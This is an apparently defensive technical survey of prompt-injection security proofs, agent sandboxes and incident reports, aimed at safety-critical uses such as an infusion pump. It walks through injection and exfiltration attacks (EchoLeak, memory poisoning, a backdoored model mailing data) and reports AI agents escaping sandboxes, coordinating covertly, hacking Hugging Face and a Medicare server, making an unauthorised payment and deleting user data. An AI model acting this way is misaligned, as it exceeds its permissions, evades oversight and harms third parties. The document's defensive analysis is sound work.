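CaMeL leaked secrets partly through ordinary code that ran outside its label checks. A theorem that covers the whole agent, including the code that restarts a failed plan, would rule out such gaps. Two theories published in 2026 aim for such a theorem and use proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. Much of what they prove is about leaks of secrets, whereas safety standards are mainly about harm.

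*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier defence that focused on integrity, which means that less trusted data must not influence more trusted data. The infusion pump needs this property because text in the patient's notes should not influence the dose. But according to Garby and colleagues, the proof covers only one fixed architecture.

### Why noninterference rejects useful agents

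*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, which Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey published in November 2026, gives the example of a calendar assistant. The user tells it to reply to anyone who asks for a meeting, including strangers, with the times when the user is free. If the user is free on Tuesday in one run and on Thursday in another, a stranger who sends the same request in both gets different replies, so private data has affected what an outsider sees. Noninterference forbids this, even though the user asked for it.

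The developer could write a policy that lists what the assistant may release, but every task would need its own policy. Calling the assistant insecure whenever it obeys an instruction planted in an email would be simpler, but too strict. For example, if a stranger emails "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys, the stranger learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### The LLMbda calculus

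Garby and colleagues kept noninterference and made every exception to it explicit. In February 2026 they introduced LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. A program can send text to a language model and run the answer as code. It can also clear the conversation or copy it for a side task. As in FIDES, the conversation and every value carry trust and secrecy labels, which pass to any result based on that data. A programmer can build the dual-model pattern in a few lines by copying the conversation, clearing the copy and letting the model read the email there.

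Since a language model's answers vary, the main theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting points that differ only in data an observer may not see. Let μ(*r*) and ν(*r*) be the probabilities that the program finishes with visible result *r* from each. The theorem states that some ω exists, with total probability at most 1, such that for every *r*

μ(*r*) ≤ ω(*r*) and ν(*r*) ≤ ω(*r*)

If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both equal ω and the observer learns nothing. If it sometimes fails to finish, μ and ν can differ a little. For example, if it fails to finish in 4 per cent of runs from one starting point and 6 per cent from the other, the probability of any visible result can differ by at most 6 percentage points. The theorem has to allow this difference because a label check can stop the program, and whether it does may depend on a secret.

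The theorem holds for every program in the language, whatever code the model writes. Garby and colleagues contrast this with FIDES, whose theorem covers one agent loop with a fixed structure, and with CaMeL, which has no comparable theorem. The formal model of FIDES by Costa and colleagues does have a fixed loop, which passes the latest message to a planner that can query the language model, call a tool or answer the user. Designers can plug in different planners and tools, so the formal model is not limited to one product.

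Garby and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, and the theorems apply to the same interpreter that calls the language model. Their agent retries failed plans inside the language, so its retries can't leak the way CaMeL's can. It tests its code on invented data until the code works, and only then writes the final plan and runs it on real data.

For a safety claim, the theorem is most useful when applied to tool arguments. In one example, the email tool accepts a message only if the subject and body are trusted. The theorem then implies that an untrusted email cannot change the subject or body of any message the tool accepts. The recipient's address is not protected, because the tool accepts untrusted addresses. Similarly, if a pump tool accepted only a trusted weight, the developer could prove that the patient's notes cannot alter the weight. This is close to the Collins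 test for aircraft partitions.

Some tasks need an exception. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill described in a file, the agent has to use an untrusted account number. LLMbda's "endorse" command relabels such a value as trusted. Three of the 16 banking tasks that Garby and colleagues tested are impossible without it. Both successful attacks on their agent involved one of these tasks. The attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request, and the agent's plan endorsed what it read there. When the researchers removed the command, the agent blocked that attack.

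A second theorem shows that endorsing a value cannot leak secrets, but not that the value is safe to act on. If the pump's agent endorsed a weight from the notes, the patient's records would stay confidential, but the proof that the notes cannot alter the dose would no longer apply.

The developer can limit endorsement to a fixed list of values, such as the pharmacist's eight messages, but Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a bound on how much influence an attacker would still have. All of these guarantees also depend on the developer labelling every data source correctly and putting a check in every sensitive tool.

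### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol avoids writing a release policy by comparing the agent with a reference agent. The idea comes from researchers who study speculative execution by comparing a processor that runs ahead with one that executes instructions in order.

The theory covers agents that, like CaMeL, fix their plan before reading any untrusted text. A language model carries out steps of the plan such as writing a summary. A monitor, written in ordinary code, allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted text. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in the text it reads.

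The theory assumes that the attacker writes the untrusted text and chooses which text the real agent's model will obey, and when. A proof against this attacker does not depend on how well the model was trained.

Let *A*(*s*, *e*) be what the attacker sees when the real agent holds the secret *s* and reads the attacker's text *e*, and let *R*(*s*, *e*) be the same for the reference agent. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

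if *A*(*s*₁, *e*) ≠ *A*(*s*₂, *e*) for some *e*, then *R*(*s*₁, *e*′) ≠ *R*(*s*₂, *e*′) for some *e*′

If an attacker can tell two secrets apart by planting an instruction, some text must let the attacker tell them apart even when the agent never obeys planted instructions.

The calendar assistant passes the test when the planted instruction is "send your calendar", because a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the calendar too. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and obeys an email that says "also include the reset code", it fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

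Dongol points out a weakness in the definition, which is that *e*′ can differ for each pair of secrets. Suppose the task is to tell callers whether their guess at a four-digit code is right. A caller can distinguish any two codes by guessing one of them. An agent that obeys a planted instruction to send the whole code therefore counts as relatively secure, although an honest caller might need 9,999 guesses to learn as much. Under a stricter version, in which *e*′ depends only on *e*, this agent is not relatively secure.

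### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule in the monitor that takes certain tools away when the agent first reads untrusted text. Suppose an agent looks up a private account number, reads an attacker's email and shows the user a summary. The email tells the model to fetch a web page whose address contains the account number. If the model does so and the monitor allows the request, the attacker can read the number from it. A fence that removes the web tool when the agent reads the email makes the monitor deny the request.

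Dongol proved that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, whatever instructions the model obeys, under these conditions:

- the fence covers every tool that a planted instruction could call, and nothing gives those tools back;
- each planted instruction causes a single tool call;
- the moments when the model obeys do not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers;
- every tool call and every read goes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see refused calls;
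- the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the real agent tries a planted call, the monitor denies it and nothing else changes, so the reference agent can wait. The real agent then continues with the next step of its plan, so it makes the same successful calls as the reference agent, in the same order. The proof also holds under the stricter definition.

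The second condition matters because some planted instructions might change stored data instead of calling a tool. If an instruction replaced an ordinary reply with a secret, the plan itself would send the secret through a permitted tool. A fence alone can't prevent this, but running such instructions in a sandbox that discards their changes can, if the fence also covers any reads they attempt.

An agent that handles one request after another has to get its tools back, and this is safe only in a fresh session that clears everything the model retains from untrusted text. An agent with long-term memory may not meet this condition, because a planted instruction could survive in the memory. The theorem for agents that run indefinitely also requires the model to eventually stop following planted instructions and return to the plan.

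A fence can make a task impossible. The nurse asked an agent to summarise an email and send the summary to Dr Lee, which requires sending something after reading untrusted text. If the fence covers the email tool, the agent can't send the summary. It still passes the test, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't send it either. An agent whose monitor denies every call passes for the same reason, so the developer has to measure task completion separately. On the pump, a reminder that never arrives could be a hazard.

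### Early, middle and late fences

In some of Dongol's examples, the plan has to read an untrusted email and a secret, and the result depends on when the plan locks the tool for sending messages.

| Fence | Order of steps | What a planted instruction could send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read the secret, lock the tool | The secret, before the lock |
| Middle | Read the email, lock the tool, read the secret | Private data already in memory, before the lock |
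| Early | Lock the tool before reading the email | Nothing |

The middle fence can leak data from an earlier session, which the agent may still hold and the model can send as soon as it has read the email. A reviewer could easily miss this and approve the fence, because the secret named in the task arrives only after the tool is gone. Only the early fence is secure against every planted instruction, again if each one causes a single call.

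### Approvals and timing

Another option is to let the agent send messages after reading untrusted text, but only with a person's approval. Suppose an assistant that holds private data reads an email, waits for a nurse to approve a reply and then sends it. Its plan does not include sending that data.

If each approval permits the next message regardless of its content, a planted instruction can make the agent send private data first. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the nurse's reply.

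Approving the exact text of the reply prevents this, but its timing can still reveal information. The planted instruction might tell the model to send the private data just before the planned reply.

| Private data | Planted message | Planned reply | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the approved reply | Denied | Sent | The approved reply, at the planned step |
| Same as the approved reply | Sent | Denied | The approved reply, one step early |

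An attacker who sees only the messages receives the same text either way, so the assistant is relatively secure. An attacker who also sees when each step happens learns whether the private data matches the reply. The reference agent never reveals this, so the assistant is not relatively secure against that attacker.

A safety engineer would care little about this leak and more about another part of the result, Dongol's proof that every approved reply is eventually sent and that nothing else is, provided the model does not obey planted instructions forever. If a nurse had to approve each exact infusion rate, a similar guarantee would stop planted text from setting any other rate. But it would set no deadline for applying the approved rate, and the nurse could still approve a wrong one.

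Ignoring timing can also hide larger leaks. The test for an attacker who sees only messages compares two runs only if, in both, the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one read and the next. In one example, a planted instruction makes the agent fetch a permitted web page if a secret is 0 and try to fetch a forbidden one otherwise. The attacker can learn whether the secret is 0 from whether a request appears, but this test never compares the two runs because their message counts differ. The test that includes timing detects the leak.

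### Results for 25 example agents

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and six are secure only under some assumptions. For example, an agent that uses spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking untrusted text, is secure only if the model respects the marks, which this kind of proof can't establish. An agent with CaMeL-style labels is secure if the attacker can't see refused requests, but its monitor also refuses the honest reply.

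For six of the ten agents called secure, the proof covers only the particular attack in the example. Broader results cover the other four, including the early fence and an agent that uses up its only permitted message before reading any untrusted text.

Developers can't combine these verdicts. An agent that holds private data may be secure with only an inbox and secure with only a web tool, but leak when it has both. Removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan publishes a report. An injection that reveals the same report adds no leak, but it does add one if the reference agent loses the tool for publishing the report. Developers who rely on a verdict for one agent therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever its tools change. The fence theorem is more convenient because it covers every plan that meets its conditions.

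The development has about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. Dongol generated the theorems and proofs with Claude Code's help. Isabelle checks every theorem with a small trusted core, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains, so the use of AI doesn't weaken them. That paper also warns that an AI agent could make a proof easier by weakening the statement until it is trivial. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software written by AI, lists a correct proof of a wrong specification as a remaining risk, and the approach it describes relies on people to review the specification. Dongol compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle version. A safety assessor would still have to decide whether relative security is the right property for the device.

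### Harmful actions that leak nothing

Dongol leaves several problems outside the theory:

- harmful actions that reveal no secrets;
- side channels;
- mistakes by the planner;
- agents whose model chooses every call.

The last exclusion rules out ordinary agents, which choose each tool call after reading the result of the previous one and so have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. LLMbda's theorems cover such agents, but its label checks may block many of their useful actions.

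The first exclusion matters most for safety. Suppose an attacker plants a line in the patient's notes that makes the pump's agent silence an alarm. If the attacker can't see the alarm or any other effect, they observe the same thing whatever the secrets are, so the agent counts as relatively secure. Segregation would still have failed under the medical-device standard, because the model has negatively affected a safety function.

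The fence theorem's conclusion is about secrets, but its proof shows the stronger result that the fenced agent makes the same successful calls as the reference agent, including calls that the attacker can't see. If the fence covered the alarm tool, text in the notes could not silence the alarm. A developer could use this result in a safety argument, even though Dongol's definition covers only leaks.

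The reference agent can still cause harm. It can misread the notes, and it may pass on the patient's outdated weight as the real agent does. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their work, where a model may misunderstand the user or make an unnecessary tool call even when all the data is trusted.

LLMbda's theorem about trusted arguments is closer to what a safety standard requires, because it rules out influence from the notes whether or not anyone learns a secret. The theorem doesn't show that the trusted value is correct, so a nurse's typing error would still reach the dose limiter.

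These theorems can help a manufacturer following Team-NB's guide rule out the side effects that occur through control flow and data flow in an agent's tool calls. They don't cover side effects through shared resources, such as processor time. They also assume that the agent can't reach a tool without passing the monitor or the label checks. Whether this assumption holds depends on the software that runs the agent and its tools.

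## Tool sandboxes and incident reports

The fences and label checks in those theorems work only if every tool call passes through them. An agent that can run its own code might bypass them, for example by opening a network connection directly instead of using the monitored email tool. Developers therefore run an agent's tools in a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses the tools can reach. The language model usually runs on another server. The sandbox confines the commands the model issues but does not separate the texts in its context window.

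*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, assumes that a hostile agent controls everything inside the sandbox, whether a planted instruction or the model's own mistake made it hostile. The sandbox therefore needs two boundaries. One protects the host, the computer the sandbox runs on. The other lies between the sandbox and the network, and protects both the data in the sandbox and outsiders whom the agent might attack.

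### How sandboxes confine a tool

The first five mechanisms in the table mainly protect the host, and the last two mainly control what the agent can do over the network.

| Mechanism | How it confines a tool | What the tool still shares | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The host's kernel refuses files and system calls that a policy doesn't allow | The host's kernel | The kernel and the policy |
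| Container | The tool sees only its own files, processes and network connections | The host's kernel | The kernel and the container software |
| User-space kernel | An ordinary program answers most system calls in place of the host's kernel | A smaller part of the host's kernel | That program and the part of the kernel it uses |
| Small virtual machine | The tool runs on a kernel of its own | The processor, memory and a few emulated devices | The hypervisor and the program that emulates the devices |
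| WebAssembly | The tool can use only its own block of memory and the functions the host supplies | A process on the host | The engine that runs the code, and the supplied functions |
| Network allow-list | A proxy forwards requests only to approved addresses | Every service on the list | The proxy and those services |
| Narrow credential | A service accepts only certain requests from the agent | The data in the account | The service's permission checks |

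Process restrictions are the quickest to set up. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a design for Linux meant to start in under 10 milliseconds, because an agent may run a Python command that lasts only 50 milliseconds. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a similar tool from Anthropic that restricts file and network access without a container.

Containers are the most common way to run an agent's code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Each task runs in a new container, which is destroyed afterwards. But *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a framework for running agents on server clusters, warns that a single flaw in the shared kernel is enough to let code escape. It also advises against reusing a sandbox for another user, because anything left behind could affect the next session.

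gVisor, a user-space kernel, makes the host's kernel harder to attack by passing it fewer requests. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly on it, and some software-building tools don't work well.

Small virtual machines such as Firecracker add a stronger barrier. An agent that takes over the kernel inside one still has to break out of the program that emulates the machine's devices. One commercial service starts these machines in under 200 milliseconds. The sandbox *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker partly because the host can choose exactly which channels the virtual machine gets. Attacks such as VMScape can still leak data through the processor.

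WebAssembly is an instruction format for running untrusted code inside another program. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes WebAssembly engines as memory-safe environments for agents' code. The principle is close to software fault isolation, which Rushby discusses as a software method of protecting memory in aircraft computers.

The seL4 proofs cover none of these mechanisms, so the evidence for them comes mostly from their design and from testing. Researchers also test whether leading models can escape container sandboxes, including deliberately weakened ones, and *Airlock* (2026) cites one such evaluation. Many agents run without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40 per cent of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in one. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's own contacts, so the figure is a rough indication.

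### Limits of allow-lists and credentials

An allow-list usually names whole domains, which is too coarse for many tasks. The same domain may let an agent both download a public program and upload a private file. Sandlock can also restrict requests by type and page, so a developer could allow downloads from one part of a site and block uploads. This protects the data only if the site handles the permitted requests safely.

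A credential is a password or token that identifies the agent to a service. The developer can issue one that lets the agent read a single mailbox but not delete or send anything. Some sandboxes also keep the credential outside, and the proxy adds it to the agent's requests on their way to the service. The agent then can't copy the credential, but it can still use it for any request the proxy allows.

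Limiting an agent's credentials doesn't help if the agent finds others. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that an OpenAI model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet in June 2026. The model had found the wallet's details in public without being given them by the testers. To prevent this, the developer would also have had to restrict which services the model could reach.

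### A wrong email from an intact sandbox

Suppose a hospital's agent runs in a virtual machine. A proxy lets it reach only the hospital's mail server, and its credential lets it email only the hospital's 2,000 staff. A nurse asks it to warn a patient's ward that the patient's infusion bag will be empty at 3 pm. The patient has moved from ward 3 to ward 5, but the agent relies on an old note and warns ward 3. The bag may still run out, even though no boundary has failed and the agent has used the permitted server, a valid credential and a permitted recipient.

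The hospital could issue a credential that lets the agent email only ward 5's nurses. The warning would then reach the right ward, but the agent could still write 5 pm instead of 3 pm. Only removing the email tool would prevent every wrong email, but then the agent could not send the warning.

The example suggests a way to sort incidents by cause. If the agent took an action that the boundary was supposed to block, the sandbox had a flaw. If the agent had access that its task didn't need, the permission was too wide. If the task needed the access and the agent used it harmfully, the agent misused a permitted channel. Developers can repair a flaw and withdraw an unnecessary permission. Misuse of a necessary channel is harder to prevent, because someone or something has to judge each message.

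### Flaws in the boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data sets, during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or communicate with one another. However, the sandboxes could all reach a service that stored software packages and had an internet connection for downloading more.

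The agents left messages for one another in the package service. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to make it send internet requests for them. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter access controls, but agents regained internet access through it on July 8, the day the rebuilt service appeared.

The agents went on to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtain some private data. They used credentials that people had exposed on the internet. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also reached systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account on another service.

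An analyst who examined each virtual computer separately could have missed this path because it ran through a supporting service. OpenAI now designs its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. This design would have addressed the weakness in the package service, although an agent that defeated two controls could still get out.

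The incident is poor evidence of how OpenAI's products behave, because the models ran with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later ran the same type of test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers four demonstrations or studies that researchers published that July, with no reported attacks on real users. One concerns a simpler boundary flaw in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that runs as a browser extension. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but Manifold Security found that it didn't check whether a person had made the click. Another extension in the same browser could therefore make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar.

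This could happen silently if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic in May and found that it was still exploitable eight releases later. Browsers normally keep data from different websites in separate zones, but Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that each tool in an agent's browser can move data between these zones, which can make the agent a path between websites.

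### Permissions wider than the task

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened, using emails the government released to parliament. The agent first failed to get private data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

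The agent read some of the server's internal program files and settings, listed the server's files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that OpenAI later named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June.

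The Medicare server had a flaw, but the agent could reach the server over the public internet without breaking out of a sandbox. The main cause on OpenAI's side was therefore probably an overly broad permission. A list of approved websites might not have prevented the breach, because someone researching medical spending could reasonably have included the Medicare site. Giving the agent downloaded copies of the statistics would have been safer. According to Forlini, OpenAI has since blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation.

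A configuration error can also make a permission wider than its owner intends. OpenAI reports that during an outside evaluation of its models, a mistake in the test environment gave the models access to the public internet.

An agent with wide permissions can do harm even when it stays on the user's own computer. Several developers reported in July that GPT-5.6 had deleted files and whole databases without authorisation, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor and doesn't establish what permissions each developer had granted. If the agents could delete any data the developers could, the missing boundary was between the agent's workspace and the only copy of the data.

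One remedy is to let the agent work on a copy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that agents similar to OpenAI's Codex run each task in a cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files. A mistaken deletion then affects only the snapshot, unless someone accepts the change. But the snapshot wouldn't protect a database elsewhere if the agent had a credential that allowed it to delete the data there.

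Permissions can also grow after a user grants them. The Next Web's article describes another study, this one of connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for six weeks, and 931 of them changed. Suppliers added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. The Dropbox connector grew from 8 tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, of which 4 could. The study found no data loss from these changes, but a safety analysis of the original 8 tools would not have covered the new ones.

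### Permitted channels misused

EchoLeak was a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that Copilot put outsiders' emails in the same context window as confidential company documents. An outsider's email could make Copilot add confidential details to a web address in its answer. The employee's software then requested that address automatically, so the details left the company even if the employee clicked nothing.

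Microsoft had installed three protections. A classifier meant to detect planted instructions missed the email, and a filter meant to remove outside links missed the address. The third was a list of domains from which the employee's software could load images. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from other sites on request, so the data left through an approved address. OpenAI's package service created the same problem. An allow-list effectively includes every site that a listed service will contact for the agent.

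Researchers at Aim Security discovered the EchoLeak attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, before the researchers published the attack in June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection extracted data from a working product, but the known extraction was a demonstration by researchers.

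Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text and keeping it separate from internal documents. With marks alone, the outcome would depend on the model's training, as the attack trials showed. Blocking Copilot's answers from loading anything from the internet would be a firmer control, but employees would lose legitimate images from other sites.

Long-term memory is another permitted channel. In one of the July demonstrations, researchers connected an agent to a test inbox and sent it emails containing instructions. In more than half the cases, the agent saved the instructions to its memory without telling the user. The agent had permission to use both the inbox and the memory, and no boundary stopped text in the inbox from reaching the memory. The saved instructions could influence later sessions until someone removed them. Using a new container for each session would not help if the sessions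 shared this memory.

Misuse can also begin in the model itself. David Kaplan of the security company Origin built a model whose altered weights made it steal data through an email tool. A filter on incoming text would have found nothing because no document contained the malicious instruction. The sandbox would have allowed the email tool because the agent needed it. A narrower list of allowed recipients might still have stopped the theft, since that control doesn't depend on where the instruction came from.

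### Incidents that came to light late

An incident can prove that a path exists in a working system, which a dependency analysis on paper can't do, but it can't show how often agents take that path. The review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and the company had disclosed 19 incidents by October 16. Dividing 19 by one billion, which gives about 1 in 50 million, could understate the failure rate because many of the runs may have had no chance to cause such an incident and the reviewers may have missed others. So the result doesn't show that the system meets even SIL 4's limit on failures per demand, although it falls below that limit.

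Detection was slow even in serious cases. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company recorded the Medicare breach internally by August 12, almost two months after it happened, and emailed the Australian agency on September 10. The agency didn't notice the email until the next day.

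In another case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The absence of a report is weak evidence of safety. Suppose half of all agents of some type have caused an incident, and only 1 in 5 of those agents has been reported. Out of 100 such agents, 90 have clean records: 40 that caused an incident and 50 that did not. An agent with a clean record therefore has a 40 in 90, or 44 per cent, chance of having caused an incident, compared with 50 per cent before anyone checked its record.

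## Experiments on shared training data and common errors

A sandbox or a kernel limits what one part of a system can do to another while both are running. It can't prevent a common-cause failure, and neither can running the models on separate computers. If the pump's model and a second model that reviews its messages both learned from web pages that confuse two drugs, the first may write the wrong drug name and the second may approve it, because the mistake was in both models' weights before either started running.

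Models can also learn the same mistake from a shared base model, text that one of them wrote, or the same training method. For example, if the people who rated both models' answers preferred short ones, both might learn to leave out warnings. Dependent failure analysis can list these shared causes, and TR 5469 advises developers to vary some of them, but only measurement can show how much protection a second model adds.

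### How a shared cause limits redundancy

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. Let *p* be the probability that one channel fails on a demand, and let β be the fraction of its failures whose cause also makes the other channel fail. If the remaining failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail is about

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

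If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and no failures share a cause (β = 0), both fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of the failures share a cause (β = 0.1), both fail from a shared cause in 0.1 × 0.001 of demands, or once in 10,000, and independent failures coincide less than once in a million. The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as independence predicts. One failure in a million demands is better than SIL 4 requires, but the rate with shared causes falls just short of SIL 4.

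The first term dominates, which makes such a system hard to improve. Halving each channel's failure rate would cut the joint failure rate to a quarter if the channels were independent, but only to about half here. Adding a third channel with the same shared cause would barely reduce it.

β is hard to find. According to Lundteigen, IEC 61508's guide to reliability calculations is about hardware, so it does not give a value for two language models. Measuring a very low joint failure rate is also impractical, since showing that the rate is at most 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a joint failure. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires.

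### Programs written by different people

Some engineers hoped to make conventional software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

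Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But in 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed on the same input. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment and a recent repeat. In two tests, eight programs failed.

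About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs could also fail together without containing the same fault. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs.

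The critics, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, had argued that a more rigorous development process would have eliminated most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had not tested whether their own programs failed independently. A group led by NASA had run such a test on 20 programs from four universities, developed with a method close to the critics' own, and it also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

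Voting still helped. On average, a group of three versions failed on about 40 of the million inputs, compared with 702 for a single version. But if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group would have failed on only about one input.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. That alone can cause joint failures. Suppose 1 case in 100 is hard, and each of two models fails on a tenth of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each model then fails on 1 case in 1,000 overall. Even if they fail independently on the hard cases, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 case in 10,000, the same rate that a β of 0.1 would give. Training the models on different data would not help if the same cases remained hard for both.

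### Programs written by AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of these made no mistakes in the next million tests. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, while independent failures would be expected to produce 115 such inputs.

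The table compares the two experiments. Its last column shows the failures of three voting programs divided by those of one program. This ratio treats every failure of the group as a common-cause failure.

| Experiment | Average failures per million, one program | Average failures per million, three programs voting | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Knight and Leveson) | 702 | About 40 | About 0.06 |
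| Coding agents (Ron and colleagues) | 387 | 131 | 0.34 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs, but voting removed only about two-thirds of the agents' failures on average, compared with 94 per cent of the students'. About 68 per cent of the possible groups of three never failed, while the worst failed on 419 inputs. Most of the joint failures occurred because many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, so using a different company's agent often made no difference.

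This was one small program, and each combination of agent, model and language wrote it only once. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

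### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Programs that a model writes are conventional code once they are finished, but the pump's reviewer would itself be a language model, so how often two models give the same wrong answer matters more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

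Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. A manufacturer who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones will therefore probably see fewer errors, but the two models may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

Shared wrong answers matter most in designs that compare two channels. Knight and Leveson give the example of the Airbus A310, which runs two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnects the system if their outputs differ too much. Such a comparison detects a mistake only if the other channel gives a different answer. In the first collection, this check would have missed 60 per cent of the cases in which both models were wrong.

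Voting can do worse than relying on one model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

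Models also make similar errors when they have no fixed options to choose from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rise and fall exactly together. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3.

Joint error rates for pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a larger group are wrong together. Suppose three models each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on 10. If those 10 questions are the same for every pair, all three models get them wrong, but if they are different for each pair, at least one model is right on every question.

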